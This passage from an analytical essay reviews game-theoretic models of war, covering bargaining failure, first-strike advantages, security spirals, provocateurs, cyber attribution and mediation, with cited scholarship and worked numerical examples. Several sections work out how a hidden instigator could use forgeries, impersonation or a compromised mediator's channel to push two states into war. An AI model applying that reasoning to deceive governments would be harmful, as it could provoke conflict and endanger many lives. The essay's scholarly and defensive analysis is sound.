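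In this situation A is indifferent between attacking and waiting, so a small piece of forged evidence could determine which it chooses. An instigator is therefore more likely to succeed with two states that suspect each other of hiding weapons than with two that feel secure. However, a government that expects forgeries will give such evidence less weight.

Debs and Monteiro apply their model to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The US government claimed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and had found no active nuclear programme when the invasion began the following March. American investigators later found none of the stockpiles their government had described. Saddam Hussein had a reason not to prove that Iraq lacked these weapons. He told an American interrogator after his capture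 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his refusal of inspections.

The Iraq War fits Debs and Monteiro's account quite well if American leaders discounted the inspections because Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before. But if they wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons, the weapons were largely a justification, and better evidence would not have stopped them.

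The run-up to the war also included a forgery. On 7 March 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The invasion went ahead less than two weeks later, so by then the American case did not depend on the documents. Iraq is good evidence that a false belief about hidden weapons can survive months of checking, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could create one, because the United States already had a long record of hostility towards Iraq and expected to win easily.

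Some writers see artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed human abilities, as a future source of such fears. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether its development could tempt states to attack their rivals first. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations and finds a significant risk of what it calls pre-emptive war. In the sense used here, such a war would be preventive, because the fear behind it is of a shift in power. Inspection might help little, since some contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* consider traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI.

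### First-strike advantages and preemptive war

Preemptive war involves a much shorter delay. Fearon compares the problem to that of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone.

Let A's chance of winning be pf if it strikes first and ps if B does. A will not attack if its share of the disputed territory is larger than pf − cA. B will not attack if A's share is smaller than ps + cB. No share satisfies both conditions if the advantage of striking first, pf − ps, is greater than the total costs of war, cA + cB.

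Suppose war costs each side 0.1. If A has a 0.55 chance of winning when it strikes first and a 0.45 chance when B does, any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 keeps the peace. If the chances are 0.65 and 0.35, A needs at least 0.55 and B will concede at most 0.45, so no division is safe. Both sides would still prefer many divisions to war, but under any division at least one of them could do better by striking first.

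A first-strike advantage creates the gunslingers' problem only if it raises the attacker's odds of winning. If striking first only lowers the attacker's losses, the range of stable deals narrows but does not disappear. New weapons that make both total victory and total defeat more likely may even make war less attractive to governments that care most about survival.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out peace by themselves. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until that July. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, likewise concludes that these advantages rarely outweigh the costs of war. Smaller advantages can still make other causes of war more dangerous. If war costs each side 0.1, and A's chance of winning is 0.55 when it strikes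 first and 0.45 when B does, a disagreement of 0.1 about A's prospects is enough to rule out a deal, compared with 0.2 when neither side gains from striking first.

An instigator would probably find it hard to fake a first-strike advantage, because general staffs spend years studying the question and know their own forces well. Faking signs of an imminent attack might work better. Suppose A holds half the territory, its chances of winning are again 0.55 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does, and it thinks B will attack with probability r. Striking first is worth 0.45 to A. Waiting is worth 0.35 if B attacks and 0.5 if it does not, so A strikes if r is above one third. If the chances are 0.51 and 0.49, A strikes only if r is above 0.82. The same false warning could therefore start a war between states with vulnerable forces and have no effect on states that can absorb a first strike. These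 thresholds are calculated with r fixed, but B may be making the same calculation about A, which Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

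## Models of the security dilemma and the conflict spiral

A government that fears an attack usually takes precautions long before it thinks of striking first. It buys weapons, calls up reserves or moves troops to the border, and its rival has to decide what these steps mean. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the example of the British and German navies before 1914. Britain needed a large fleet to protect its shipping, but the same fleet could seize Germany's colonies and trade. When Germany built up its own navy, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German navy was aimed at Britain, but thought the British often overlooked how exposed Germany already was to them.

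### When firmness frightens and when it deters

In his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis contrasted two explanations of war. In the spiral model, state A mistakes a frightened state B for an aggressive one and takes a firm line, which makes B more afraid. In the deterrence model, A mistakes an aggressive B for a frightened one and makes concessions, which persuade B that A will not fight. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, in both models a government causes a war by choosing a policy that it expects to make its rival comply.

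Governments have made both mistakes. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, notes that the appeasers of the 1930s completely misread Hitler, and that Hitler doubted in the summer of 1939 that Britain would fight. The right policy depends on what the rival wants, which can be hard to establish even after the archives have opened. Jervis thought it was still uncertain whether Britain had judged German intentions correctly before 1914.

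Game theorists call actions strategic complements when one side's aggression makes the other more inclined to aggression, and strategic substitutes when it makes the other back down. The standard example of complements is the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts that the others will stay goes after a hare. The standard example of substitutes is chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who is convinced that the other will not swerve has good reason to swerve himself. Baliga and Sjöström write that fear triggers aggression in the stag hunt, while a lack of fear triggers it in chicken.

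Baliga and Sjöström also show how one situation can turn into the other. In their model, two states may each try to seize disputed land. If holding the land makes a state much more likely to win a war, the states' actions tend to be complements. If the losses from war are large enough, the actions are substitutes, because giving way is better than fighting. Forged evidence that A is about to seize the land might therefore provoke B when actions are complements and make B yield when they are substitutes.

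### The fear threshold

Acemoglu and Wolitzky express the spiral model as a simple game. An ordinary state, which they call normal, receives these payoffs:

| | Rival stays peaceful | Rival acts aggressively |
|---|---|---|
| **State stays peaceful** | 1 | −l |
| **State acts aggressively** | g | 0 |

Here g is less than 1 and l is greater than 0, so a normal state does best by matching whatever its rival does. A bad state always acts aggressively. Let μ be the probability, in A's view, that B is bad, and suppose that a normal B would stay peaceful. On average, A gets (1 − μ) − μl by staying peaceful and (1 − μ)g by acting aggressively. It therefore stays peaceful only if

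μ ≤ (1 − g)/(1 − g + l).

If g is 0.5 and l is 1, the threshold is one third. If being struck is four times as damaging, so that l is 4, A acts aggressively once it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that B is bad. If l is 0.25, the threshold rises to two thirds. Jervis illustrates the difference with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours and might have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' affairs.

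Peace requires both states to be below their thresholds, so one frightened state is enough to prevent it, even if everyone knows that state is harmless. Trust does not guarantee peace either, because each state will still act aggressively if it expects the other to. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but omitted the possibility that neither would.

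The threshold changes if B can see what A does before responding. A then gains nothing by acting aggressively, because B will respond in kind. If B mistakes a peaceful act for an aggressive one 4 per cent of the time, with g at 0.5 and l at 1, A will stay peaceful as long as it believes the chance that B is bad is below 48 per cent, rather than below one third.

### How fear multiplies

Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) asks whether a small initial risk of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side feared that the other would attack out of fear. In his parable, an armed homeowner meets a burglar, and each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

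In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a few aggressors can drive everyone else to war. Suppose two governments each hold half of a territory worth 1, fighting costs each of them 0.19, and striking first raises a government's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.71. Each government also has a reluctance to attack, known only to itself, that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. One government in ten is reluctant so little that it would attack even a peaceful rival. Fear of meeting such a rival leads slightly more reluctant governments to attack too, which raises the share of attackers to 19.5 per cent. The same reasoning then raises it to 28.5 per cent, and after fourteen steps every government attacks, although all of them would prefer peace to a war in which both sides attack.

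This result depends heavily on how reluctant governments are. If their reluctance ranges up to 0.4 instead, nearly half would refuse to strike first however frightened they were. One government in twenty would attack a peaceful rival, and fear would nearly double the share of attackers, to just under one in ten, but would not make war inevitable.

The multiplier can start without a lie. *Reciprocal Fear and Castle Doctrine* (Sethi 2012) applies the same reasoning to homicide, where weaker policing or easier access to guns can make people more willing to kill before someone kills them.

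### Kydd on reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that rational states can often escape this trap by sending costly signals of peaceful intent. In Baliga and Sjöström's version of his 1997 model, each government first decides whether to mobilize, and only a government that has mobilized can attack. Refusing to mobilize is a credible signal because it leaves the government exposed if its rival is an aggressor.

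In the first example above, where war was certain, about 82 per cent of governments would now choose not to mobilize. The chance of war would fall to about 20 per cent. Most wars would involve at least one government that would have attacked a peaceful rival, and only about 3 per cent would be between two governments that both wanted security. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with Kydd's conclusion that tragic spirals between security seekers are "likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts".

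Kydd also showed why it can be worth making the first peaceful gesture to a rival one does not trust. With the same payoffs as before (g at 0.5 and l at 1), if A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is bad, A would act aggressively in a single encounter. But if they will meet twice, a peaceful first move gives A a total of 2 if B is normal and −1 if B is bad, or 0.8 on average. An aggressive first move gives A only 0.3 on average, because a normal B would conclude that A was bad and act aggressively in the second encounter. The gesture works only if an aggressor would not also make it as a prelude to striking later.

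If a forgery makes a state look dangerous, the state may be able to persuade its rival that it is not, provided it knows the rival has become suspicious.

### Mistakes that only one side can see

Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that Kydd's optimistic conclusion may not hold when states face each other repeatedly. In their model, two states take turns to move first. A peaceful act sometimes looks aggressive, but an aggressive act never looks peaceful. Suppose each state starts with a 10 per cent fear that the other is bad, l is still 1, and B misreads 4 per cent of peaceful acts. If A's first act looks aggressive, B's fear jumps to 74 per cent, because a bad A always looks aggressive and a normal A rarely does. An apparently aggressive act raises B's fear less when such mistakes are more common. If B misread a quarter of peaceful acts, its fear would rise only to 31 per cent, and with g at 0.5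 it would stay peaceful.

The outcome depends on whether A knows what B saw. If A knows, it understands why B has become aggressive and does not grow more suspicious. A continues to act peacefully whenever it moves first, until B reads one of its acts correctly. B then knows that A is normal, since a bad state never acts peacefully. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that when mistakes are public in this way, two normal states eventually settle into peace.

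If A does not know what B saw, it sees only that B has apparently turned hostile. B may be bad, B may have misread A, or A may be misreading B. A's fear that B is bad rises from 10 to 59 per cent, so A becomes aggressive too. B learns nothing from this, because it would expect even a normal A to respond to hostility with hostility. Neither state dares to act peacefully again, so one mistake leads to permanent conflict. Acemoglu and Wolitzky see a similar gap in perceptions over Taiwan. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, most Americans thought this was consistent with the status quo, but China saw it as a significant escalation.

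Their proof of the trap concerns a mistake in the first round. Later mistakes do less damage in the model, because a single peaceful act, if the rival reads it correctly, permanently proves that a state is normal. Real governments cannot give such lasting proof because, as Jervis points out, leaders change their minds and new leaders come to power. An old rival's good record is therefore only partial protection against a new scare.

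Some evidence suggests that hostile broadcasts can increase distrust even among unintended listeners. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite DellaVigna and colleagues (2014), who found that Croatian villages within range of Serbian radio voted more for extreme Croatian nationalists and had more anti-Serbian graffiti. But votes and graffiti are weak evidence of how broadcasts affect a government's decision to use force.

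### Why a spiral can end

A permanent trap cannot explain why most conflicts eventually end. *Cycles of Distrust* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, working paper 2012, final version 2014) offers an explanation based on short memories. Two groups deal with each other over many generations. Each generation sees how the other group last behaved towards it, but does not know how the conflict began. It responds in kind to the other group's previous generation, then decides how to treat the next.

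In their numerical example, there is a 10 per cent chance that a group is bad, and the other side misreads 4 per cent of peaceful acts. A normal group will risk a peaceful act only if it thinks the chance that its rival is bad is below 25 per cent. A single misread act starts a spiral. The table shows what a normal group believes if it sees hostility in a given round.

| Round | Chance that a mistake has started a spiral between two normal groups | Belief that the rival is bad |
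|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 74% |
| 2 | 8% | 59% |
| 5 | 18% | 38% |
| 9 | 31% | 27% |
| 10 | 34% | just under 25% |

In the first round, hostility is strong evidence that the rival is bad. By the tenth, it is much weaker evidence because there have been so many chances for a mistake, so the group tries a peaceful act. If the rival is normal and reads the act correctly, peace returns until the next mistake. The groups need only recognize that a mistake could easily have started the conflict, without discovering what it was.

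In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, better information reduces conflict only slightly. If mistakes were ten times rarer, hostility would remain convincing evidence for longer, so a group would wait until round 102 before trying peace. Two normal groups would still see hostility in about 18 per cent of rounds, down from 20 per cent. This is the main disagreement with Kydd, who expected tragic spirals to become a small share of conflicts as information improved. In the model, conflict between normal groups disappears only if their initial fear of each other also becomes very small.

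The regular timetable is artificial because it requires every generation to know which round it is in. When Acemoglu and Wolitzky drop this assumption, groups try peace at random. With the same numbers, a generation that sees hostility acts peacefully one time in twelve.

Their later survey gives the example of Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars between 1851 and 1902. In 1948, the murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán led to riots. The Conservatives saw the riots as a Liberal move against them, and a long civil war followed. Hard-line leaders arranged a power-sharing agreement in 1957. The pattern is consistent with the model, but exhaustion or a shift in power could also make war and peace alternate.

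### Arms scares as a lever

Suppose A acts aggressively if it puts the chance that B is bad at one third or higher. An instigator forges a report that B is secretly arming, and A thinks such a report is twice as likely to appear if B is bad as if it is normal. If A's initial estimate is 25 per cent, the report raises it to 40 per cent and A acts aggressively. If A starts at 10 per cent, the report raises its estimate only to 18 per cent, and A stays peaceful. To reach the threshold from 10 per cent, A would need a report at least 4.5 times as likely to appear if B is bad, and from 2 per cent, one at least 24.5 times as likely. Three reports of the original strength could raise A's estimate from 10 to 47 per cent, but only if A believed that they came from independent sources.

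A's fear that B is hostile can seem to confirm itself, as Kahn pointed out, because B reacts to A's precautions. By contrast, according to another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a false belief that B is cowardly leads to slower spirals or none, because a firm response from B shows A that B is not a coward.

The difference between public and private mistakes also affects how an instigator would deliver the lie. If a fake video circulates openly, B can see why A is alarmed and deny the story, as Israel did with the false report of its threat to Pakistan. A forged file that reaches only A's intelligence service is more dangerous, because B sees A's precautions but not the reason for them. A could tell B what it has seen, but may not want to reveal its sources.

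Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that their results would be the same if provocateurs, rather than errors of perception, produced the hostile acts. But the groups in their model know how common these acts are and allow for them. An instigator would do best against governments that thought such deceptions were rare. Each deception those governments uncovered would make the next one less convincing.

Even a successful scare might not lead to war. In these models, an aggressive act can be anything from buying weapons to invading, and two states can stay in the hostile outcome indefinitely without sustained combat. The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades without fighting a direct war. To start a war, an instigator would also need one government to move from hostile precautions to an attack.

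## Models of outside provocateurs and mediators

In the models so far, no third party decides which lies to tell or when to tell them. If the two governments know that a third party is involved, they can ask what it wants and why it is acting now. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), by Baliga and Sjöström, adds such a third party to a spiral model. The leaders of states A and B each choose to be hawkish or peaceful, and neither knows how reluctant the other is to be hawkish. An extremist with influence in A knows how reluctant A's leader is, but not B's. Before the leaders choose, he sends a public message, which requires no sacrifice from him and does no direct harm. Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped to spark the second Palestinian uprising, might be a real example of such a message.

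Everyone in the model knows what the extremist wants. If he is a provocateur, he wants A to be hawkish and B to be peaceful. It is not obvious why either leader should pay attention to someone whose aims they already know.

### How a provocation works

Suppose each leader's cost of being hawkish, c, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the payoffs are as follows:

| | Rival is peaceful | Rival is hawkish |
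|---|---|---|
| **Leader is peaceful** | 0 | −0.6 |
| **Leader is hawkish** | 0.2 − c | −c |

A leader gains 0.2 by surprising a peaceful rival and loses 0.6 if a hawkish rival surprises him. If he thinks the rival will be hawkish with probability p, he does better to be hawkish if his cost c is below 0.2 + 0.4p. A leader with a cost below 0.2 is always hawkish, and one with a cost above 0.6 is always peaceful. Those in between do what they expect the rival to do, which makes the two leaders' actions strategic complements. Without an extremist, each leader is hawkish if his cost is below one third, since p is then also one third and 0.2 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 1/3.

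The model then adds a provocateur. A provocation makes B more hawkish, which he dislikes, so he provokes only if this will also turn A from peaceful to hawkish. He does nothing if A's cost is so low that A will be hawkish anyway, or so high that A will stay peaceful anyway. When B sees a provocation, it can conclude that A is about to be hawkish, so B becomes hawkish too unless its cost is above 0.6. A expects this, so it is hawkish whenever its cost is at most 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.44.

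B also learns from the provocateur's silence that A is not one of the leaders who could have been provoked. Those leaders would all have stayed peaceful otherwise, so ruling them out makes B slightly more suspicious, and A becomes slightly more hawkish in response. When there is no provocation, A is hawkish if its cost is below 0.34, and B is hawkish if its cost is below 0.35. The provocateur therefore acts when A's cost is between 0.34 and 0.44, which happens about one time in ten.

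The table compares this case with two of Baliga and Sjöström's extensions, using the same costs and payoffs.

| | No extremist | Provocateur in A | Provocateur in A, and B's leader gains 0.1 at home by reacting | Provocateurs in both states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one provocation | – | 10.0% | 13.6% | 14.4% |
| Both leaders hawkish | 11.1% | 17.9% | 21.9% | 20.8% |
| One leader hawkish | 44.4% | 45.7% | 44.8% | 46.4% |
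| Both leaders peaceful | 44.4% | 36.3% | 33.3% | 32.8% |

Most of the rise in mutual hawkishness comes from the provocations themselves, and less than one percentage point comes from the suspicion that silence creates. Both leaders would be better off without the provocateur, whatever their costs. This is true even of the most hawkish leaders of A, who share his aims, because he makes B more hawkish.

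The leaders could also ignore the provocateur. If each expects the other to do so, neither has a reason to react, and the results are the same as without him. The model therefore shows only that a provocateur can have this effect. Once the leaders are in the habit of reacting, however, they find it hard to stop. Even a leader who plans to be hawkish wants his rival to be peaceful, so a leader who proposes ignoring the latest provocation reveals nothing about his intentions.

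### What helps and hinders a provocateur

A leader who does not react to a provocation may look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 presidential election partly because of the hostage crisis in Iran. In the example, a domestic reward of 0.1 for reacting raises the chance that B is hawkish after a provocation from 60 to 70 per cent, and lets the provocateur influence leaders of A with costs of up to 0.48. If the reward is larger than the difference between the loss from being surprised and the gain from surprising a rival, then under some further conditions the leaders can no longer ignore the provocateur. Too many leaders of B would react for domestic reasons, and A would have to allow for this.

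Adding a second provocateur, in B, makes peace less likely in the example, but Baliga and Sjöström show that it could make peace more likely with other numbers. If he stays silent, A learns that B's leader is not one he could have provoked, and so has less to fear from B than it would after a provocation by its own extremist alone.

A provocateur has no influence if the leaders' actions are strategic substitutes. A provocation that made B more hawkish would make A back down, so the provocateur would never send one. A pacifist can influence events in this case. By holding a peace rally in A, he reveals that A is about to give way, which makes B more hawkish and frightens A into giving way.

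It can be hard to know in advance whether actions are complements or substitutes. Baliga and Sjöström cite research by Jaeger and Paserman, who found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it. A provocateur can still succeed if there is a small chance that B will back down, but not if B is likely to do so.

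The model also assumes that the provocateur knows A's cost exactly. If he does not, he may frighten B into being hawkish while A stays peaceful, which is his worst outcome. Suppose A's hawkishness is worth an extra 0.1 to him, and a provocation makes each leader ten percentage points more likely to be hawkish. The provocation leaves him worse off by 0.018 on average if each leader had a 10 per cent chance of being hawkish beforehand, but better off by 0.03 if each had a 70 per cent chance. A provocateur who is unsure of his own leader therefore does better when tension is already high, because at low tension he is more likely to leave a peaceful A facing a hawkish B.

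### An instigator who wants both sides to fight

Baliga and Sjöström do not consider an instigator, a third party who wants both leaders to be hawkish, but one can infer from their model that he would have no influence if the leaders knew his aim. B learns about A from a provocation only because the provocateur wants B to be peaceful and so often has a reason to keep quiet. An instigator has no such reason and would send the more inflammatory message whatever A's cost was, so B would learn nothing about A from it. Baliga and Sjöström prove the equivalent result for a pacifist when actions are strategic complements. He always sends the more soothing message, so the leaders ignore it.

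The instigator would therefore have to pass for someone else, such as A's own extremists. Suppose he stages a provocation without knowing A's cost, and B blames the extremists. B is then hawkish with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.44, so both are hawkish 26 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as without a message. A may well suspect a fake, because it knows its own cost, and real extremists would provoke only if that cost were between 0.34 and 0.44. But A will struggle to convince B, because A would want B to calm down even if the provocation were real.

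This disguise works much less well if the leaders know the extremist may be an impostor. Suppose they know that one time in ten he is an impostor who always stages a provocation. After a provocation, B is then hawkish only 35 per cent of the time, and both leaders are hawkish 12 per cent of the time, barely more than without any message. An impostor has so much effect because real extremists rarely stage provocations, so even a small share of impostors can account for most of them. If an impostor takes the extremist's place only one time in twenty, B is hawkish after 48 per cent of provocations.

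A provocateur is also more powerful if the other side cannot distinguish his acts from the government's. Baliga and Sjöström cite Daniel Ellsberg's account of American naval patrols that returned to the Tonkin Gulf in January 1965 to provoke a North Vietnamese attack. The North Vietnamese probably could not tell whether the highest levels of the American government had approved the patrols. An instigator may therefore be more effective if he impersonates a government rather than its extremists, though the government would then have more reason to expose him.

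### Retaliation when the attacker is uncertain

If an instigator stages an attack rather than a provocation, the victim has to decide whom to punish. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) analyse this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, mainly with cyberattacks in mind. A government may perceive an attack that never happened, miss one that did, or blame the wrong attacker. In 1998, the US Department of Defense found that someone was taking sensitive data from military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The attackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

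In the model, a defender faces several possible attackers. It wants to punish the guilty one and does not want to punish an innocent one. If it gains 0.25 whenever it retaliates but also loses 1 when the target is innocent, it retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. It judges this from the technical evidence and from how often each suspect attacks. If one suspect becomes more aggressive, the defender blames it for more of the attacks and the others for fewer, so the others attack more often too.

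Better detection can weaken deterrence. In one of Baliga and colleagues' hypothetical examples, Iran is 76 per cent sure that attacks that look Israeli come from Israel, which is enough for it to retaliate. Iran then learns to detect Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but these look Saudi. It is therefore no longer sure enough to punish Saudi Arabia for attacks that look Saudi, and Saudi Arabia begins to attack more often. Some of the Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence that such attacks come from Israel falls to 67 per cent. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and both rivals attack whenever they can.

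In Baliga and colleagues' model, an attacker trying to avoid blame prefers, all else being equal, to imitate a state that is more aggressive or whose attacks are easier to detect, identify or copy. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a natural suspect because of earlier operations, including its hack of Sony Pictures.

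An attacker in this model can avoid retaliation just by creating doubt about who is responsible, but an instigator who wants the victim to retaliate against someone else has to make the victim confident that the other party did it, which is harder. Suppose an attack looks like B's work, and A needs to be 75 per cent sure that B is responsible before it retaliates. If A thinks B was ten times as likely as an impostor to launch such an attack, it is 91 per cent sure and retaliates. If it thinks B was only twice as likely, it is 67 per cent sure and does not. An aggressive B is therefore easier to frame, unless its reputation attracts so many imitators that A stops trusting the evidence. Baliga and colleagues think such concerns help to explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for cyberattacks that it traces to China.

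The instigator would also have to copy every characteristic that A expects to find. Baliga and colleagues imagine that the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses. An attack from North Korean servers without this code then looks less like North Korea's work than it did before. In their numerical example, the United States then retaliates less often when the code is missing, and North Korea attacks one time in three instead of one time in four. The discovery would also make North Korea harder to frame, as long as the forger did not know about the code.

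Doubt affects how severely a government retaliates as well as whether it does. A government with both a mild and a destructive weapon is more likely to choose the mild one when it is unsure who attacked. Baliga and colleagues point out that this can weaken deterrence. It would also hinder an instigator, since a limited reprisal is probably less likely to start a war. If the government could commit in advance, it would do best to retaliate more after some kinds of evidence, but possibly less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. Retaliating more after every suspicious attack would make an instigator's task easier.

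The model ends when the defender retaliates. It therefore describes how an instigator might cause a first reprisal against an innocent state, but not whether that state would strike back.

### Which mediators governments believe

A third party can also try to influence governments openly, by offering to mediate. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) asks when a government should believe a mediator who advises it to make a concession because its rival is ready to fight. Kydd argues that a neutral mediator has a strong reason to give this advice whether or not it is true, although people often assume that mediators must be neutral.

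The earlier example about resolve shows why. A gambles by demanding 0.95 of the territory, instead of the safe 0.65, if it puts the chance that B is tough below two thirds. Suppose A puts this chance at one half. Without a mediator, A gambles and the risk of war is 50 per cent. Now suppose a mediator has investigated B's resolve, and her findings are right four times in five. If she always reported them honestly and A believed her, A would gamble only when she reported that B was soft, and the risk of war would fall to 10 per cent.

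But a mediator who cares only about peace would not be honest. When her information suggests that B is soft, there is still a one-in-five chance that B is tough, and she can remove the risk of war by saying that B is tough. She therefore says so every time, and A learns nothing. A mediator who shares A's interests wants A to demand more if B is probably soft, since the gamble is then worth 0.86 to A on average rather than 0.65. A can therefore believe her when she says that B is tough. If war lowers her payoff by 0.1, as it does A's, she only has to care about A's share a tenth as much as A does for A to be able to believe her.

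Kydd illustrates this with two attempts at mediation. In 1982, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied that the British would not fight. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain, so he would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with Slobodan Milošević. According to a Russian source, the Russians told Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. He accepted NATO's terms. Russia was friendly to Serbia, so it had little reason to exaggerate the threat. These cases fit the argument but are weak evidence for it, and Kydd cites a rival account in which Russia was no longer on Milošević's side and the threat of invasion was unimportant. He also cites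 Gelpi's statistical study of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which states that challenged the status quo did worse if they were allied with the mediator, as one would expect if governments make concessions on a friend's advice.

Kydd leaves out mediators who gain from prolonging a conflict, but his reasoning suggests how one might operate. In his model, telling A that B is weak never lowers the risk of war and often raises it. If A knew that a mediator wanted war, it would ignore him, because he would always say that B was weak. He could do much more harm if he passed for A's friend. Suppose A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B is tough, so it makes the safe demand and there is no war. The false friend then says that B is weak. If A thinks he is honest and right four times in five, its estimate falls to 37 per cent and it makes the risky demand instead. If its first estimate was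 accurate, the risk of war is now 70 per cent.

Posing as a neutral peacemaker might work even better, because someone who wanted only peace would have no reason to invent evidence that B was weak. However, Kydd's model does not determine how A would interpret a report that B was weak. A mediator who cared only about peace would never make that report, so A might conclude that she had other aims.

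### When mediators are useful

Kydd's result depends on the mediator's aim. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), he considers a mediator who tries to persuade two parties that they can trust each other, rather than to win a concession from one of them. If the parties deal with each other only once and the mediator has no commitment to honesty, she is ineffective if she is biased towards one side or cares only about cooperation. She has to care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it, and not stand to lose too much from conflict. A friend whom A believes when she warns that B is dangerous may therefore be unable to reassure A about B.

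Acemoglu and Wolitzky group Kydd's work with Smith and Stam (2003) and Rauchhaus (2006) as studies of mediators who cannot commit in advance to what they will say, and whose usefulness therefore depends on their preferences. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues accept that bias can make a mediator credible but suggest other sources of credibility. For example, a democratic government that deceives the parties may suffer politically at home, because a free press is more likely to expose the deception. A hidden instigator has no public reputation to lose, so it could gain this sort of credibility only by impersonating someone who has one.

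Kydd points out that if a mediator relies on what the parties tell her, each will exaggerate its resolve to her just as it would to its rival. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, Fey and Ramsay showed in 2010 that a mediator is ineffective when each party's private information concerns only its own payoffs, even if she can commit herself to a rule about what to say. An instigator that relied on what the two governments told it would also hear exaggerations, so it would do better with independent sources, such as stolen documents or intercepted messages.

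Other work is more optimistic about mediators who can commit themselves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) among the papers in which the parties report privately to a mediator, for example about their military strength, and she makes recommendations according to a fixed rule. In some cases she does as well as if she could force the parties to accept her proposals. Kydd objects that such a mediator must sometimes let a conflict happen even though she has learned enough to prevent it, because otherwise a weak state could safely claim to be strong. He doubts that a real mediator who wants peace would do this.

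An instigator would be willing to let conflicts happen, but the two governments would have no reason to report honestly to someone they knew would allow conflict too often. If the instigator secretly took control of a trusted mediator's communications, it would learn what both governments had reported and could tell each that the other was weak. They would be less likely to discover these lies if they spoke only through the mediator.

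Direct contact between governments is a defence against this, and honest mediators can help arrange it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that helping states recognize when they have misread each other may be one of the most important things international organizations do. Fey and Ramsay cite a count in which 30 per cent of crises between 1918 and 1996 involved mediation. An instigator would therefore often have to compete with a third party trying to prevent the war.

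## Historical counts of accidental, preemptive and preventive wars

The models describe several ways a false belief or frightened reaction could lead to war, but not how often wars have begun in those ways. Scholars who have tried to count such wars disagree, mostly because they use different rules for deciding how a war began.

### How scholars code the origin of a war

To classify the origin of a war, a scholar has to decide who started it and why. In the Correlates of War catalogue, the initiator is the side that made the first attack in strength. In a companion catalogue of militarized disputes, it is the state that took the first military action, which may be only a threat or a few shots. On a strict reading of this second rule, Poland started the Second World War. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, found that the two catalogues list different initiators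 for 22 of the 79 interstate wars between 1816 and 1997.

It is harder to code why a state attacked than which state attacked first. Betts (2003) observes in *Striking First* that victims always call an attack aggression and attackers always call it preventive or preemptive. A coder who relied on public justifications would classify almost every war as preventive or preemptive. Coders can instead read what leaders said and wrote in private, which takes judgement and good archives. They can also infer the motive from what kind of state attacked what kind of target. This is quicker and easier to repeat but can misclassify individual wars.

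Scholars also disagree about which events to include. Lebow (2025), in *Why Nations Still Fight*, rejects any threshold of battle deaths and counts 88 significant uses of force between states since 1945, including many that governments called interventions. Another list he cites has only about fifty wars for the postwar period.

### Reiter's three preemptive wars

The political scientist Dan Reiter made the best-known count of preemptive wars in a 1995 article subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen". He called a war preemptive if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. Of 67 interstate wars between 1816 and 1980, he counted only three as preemptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967.

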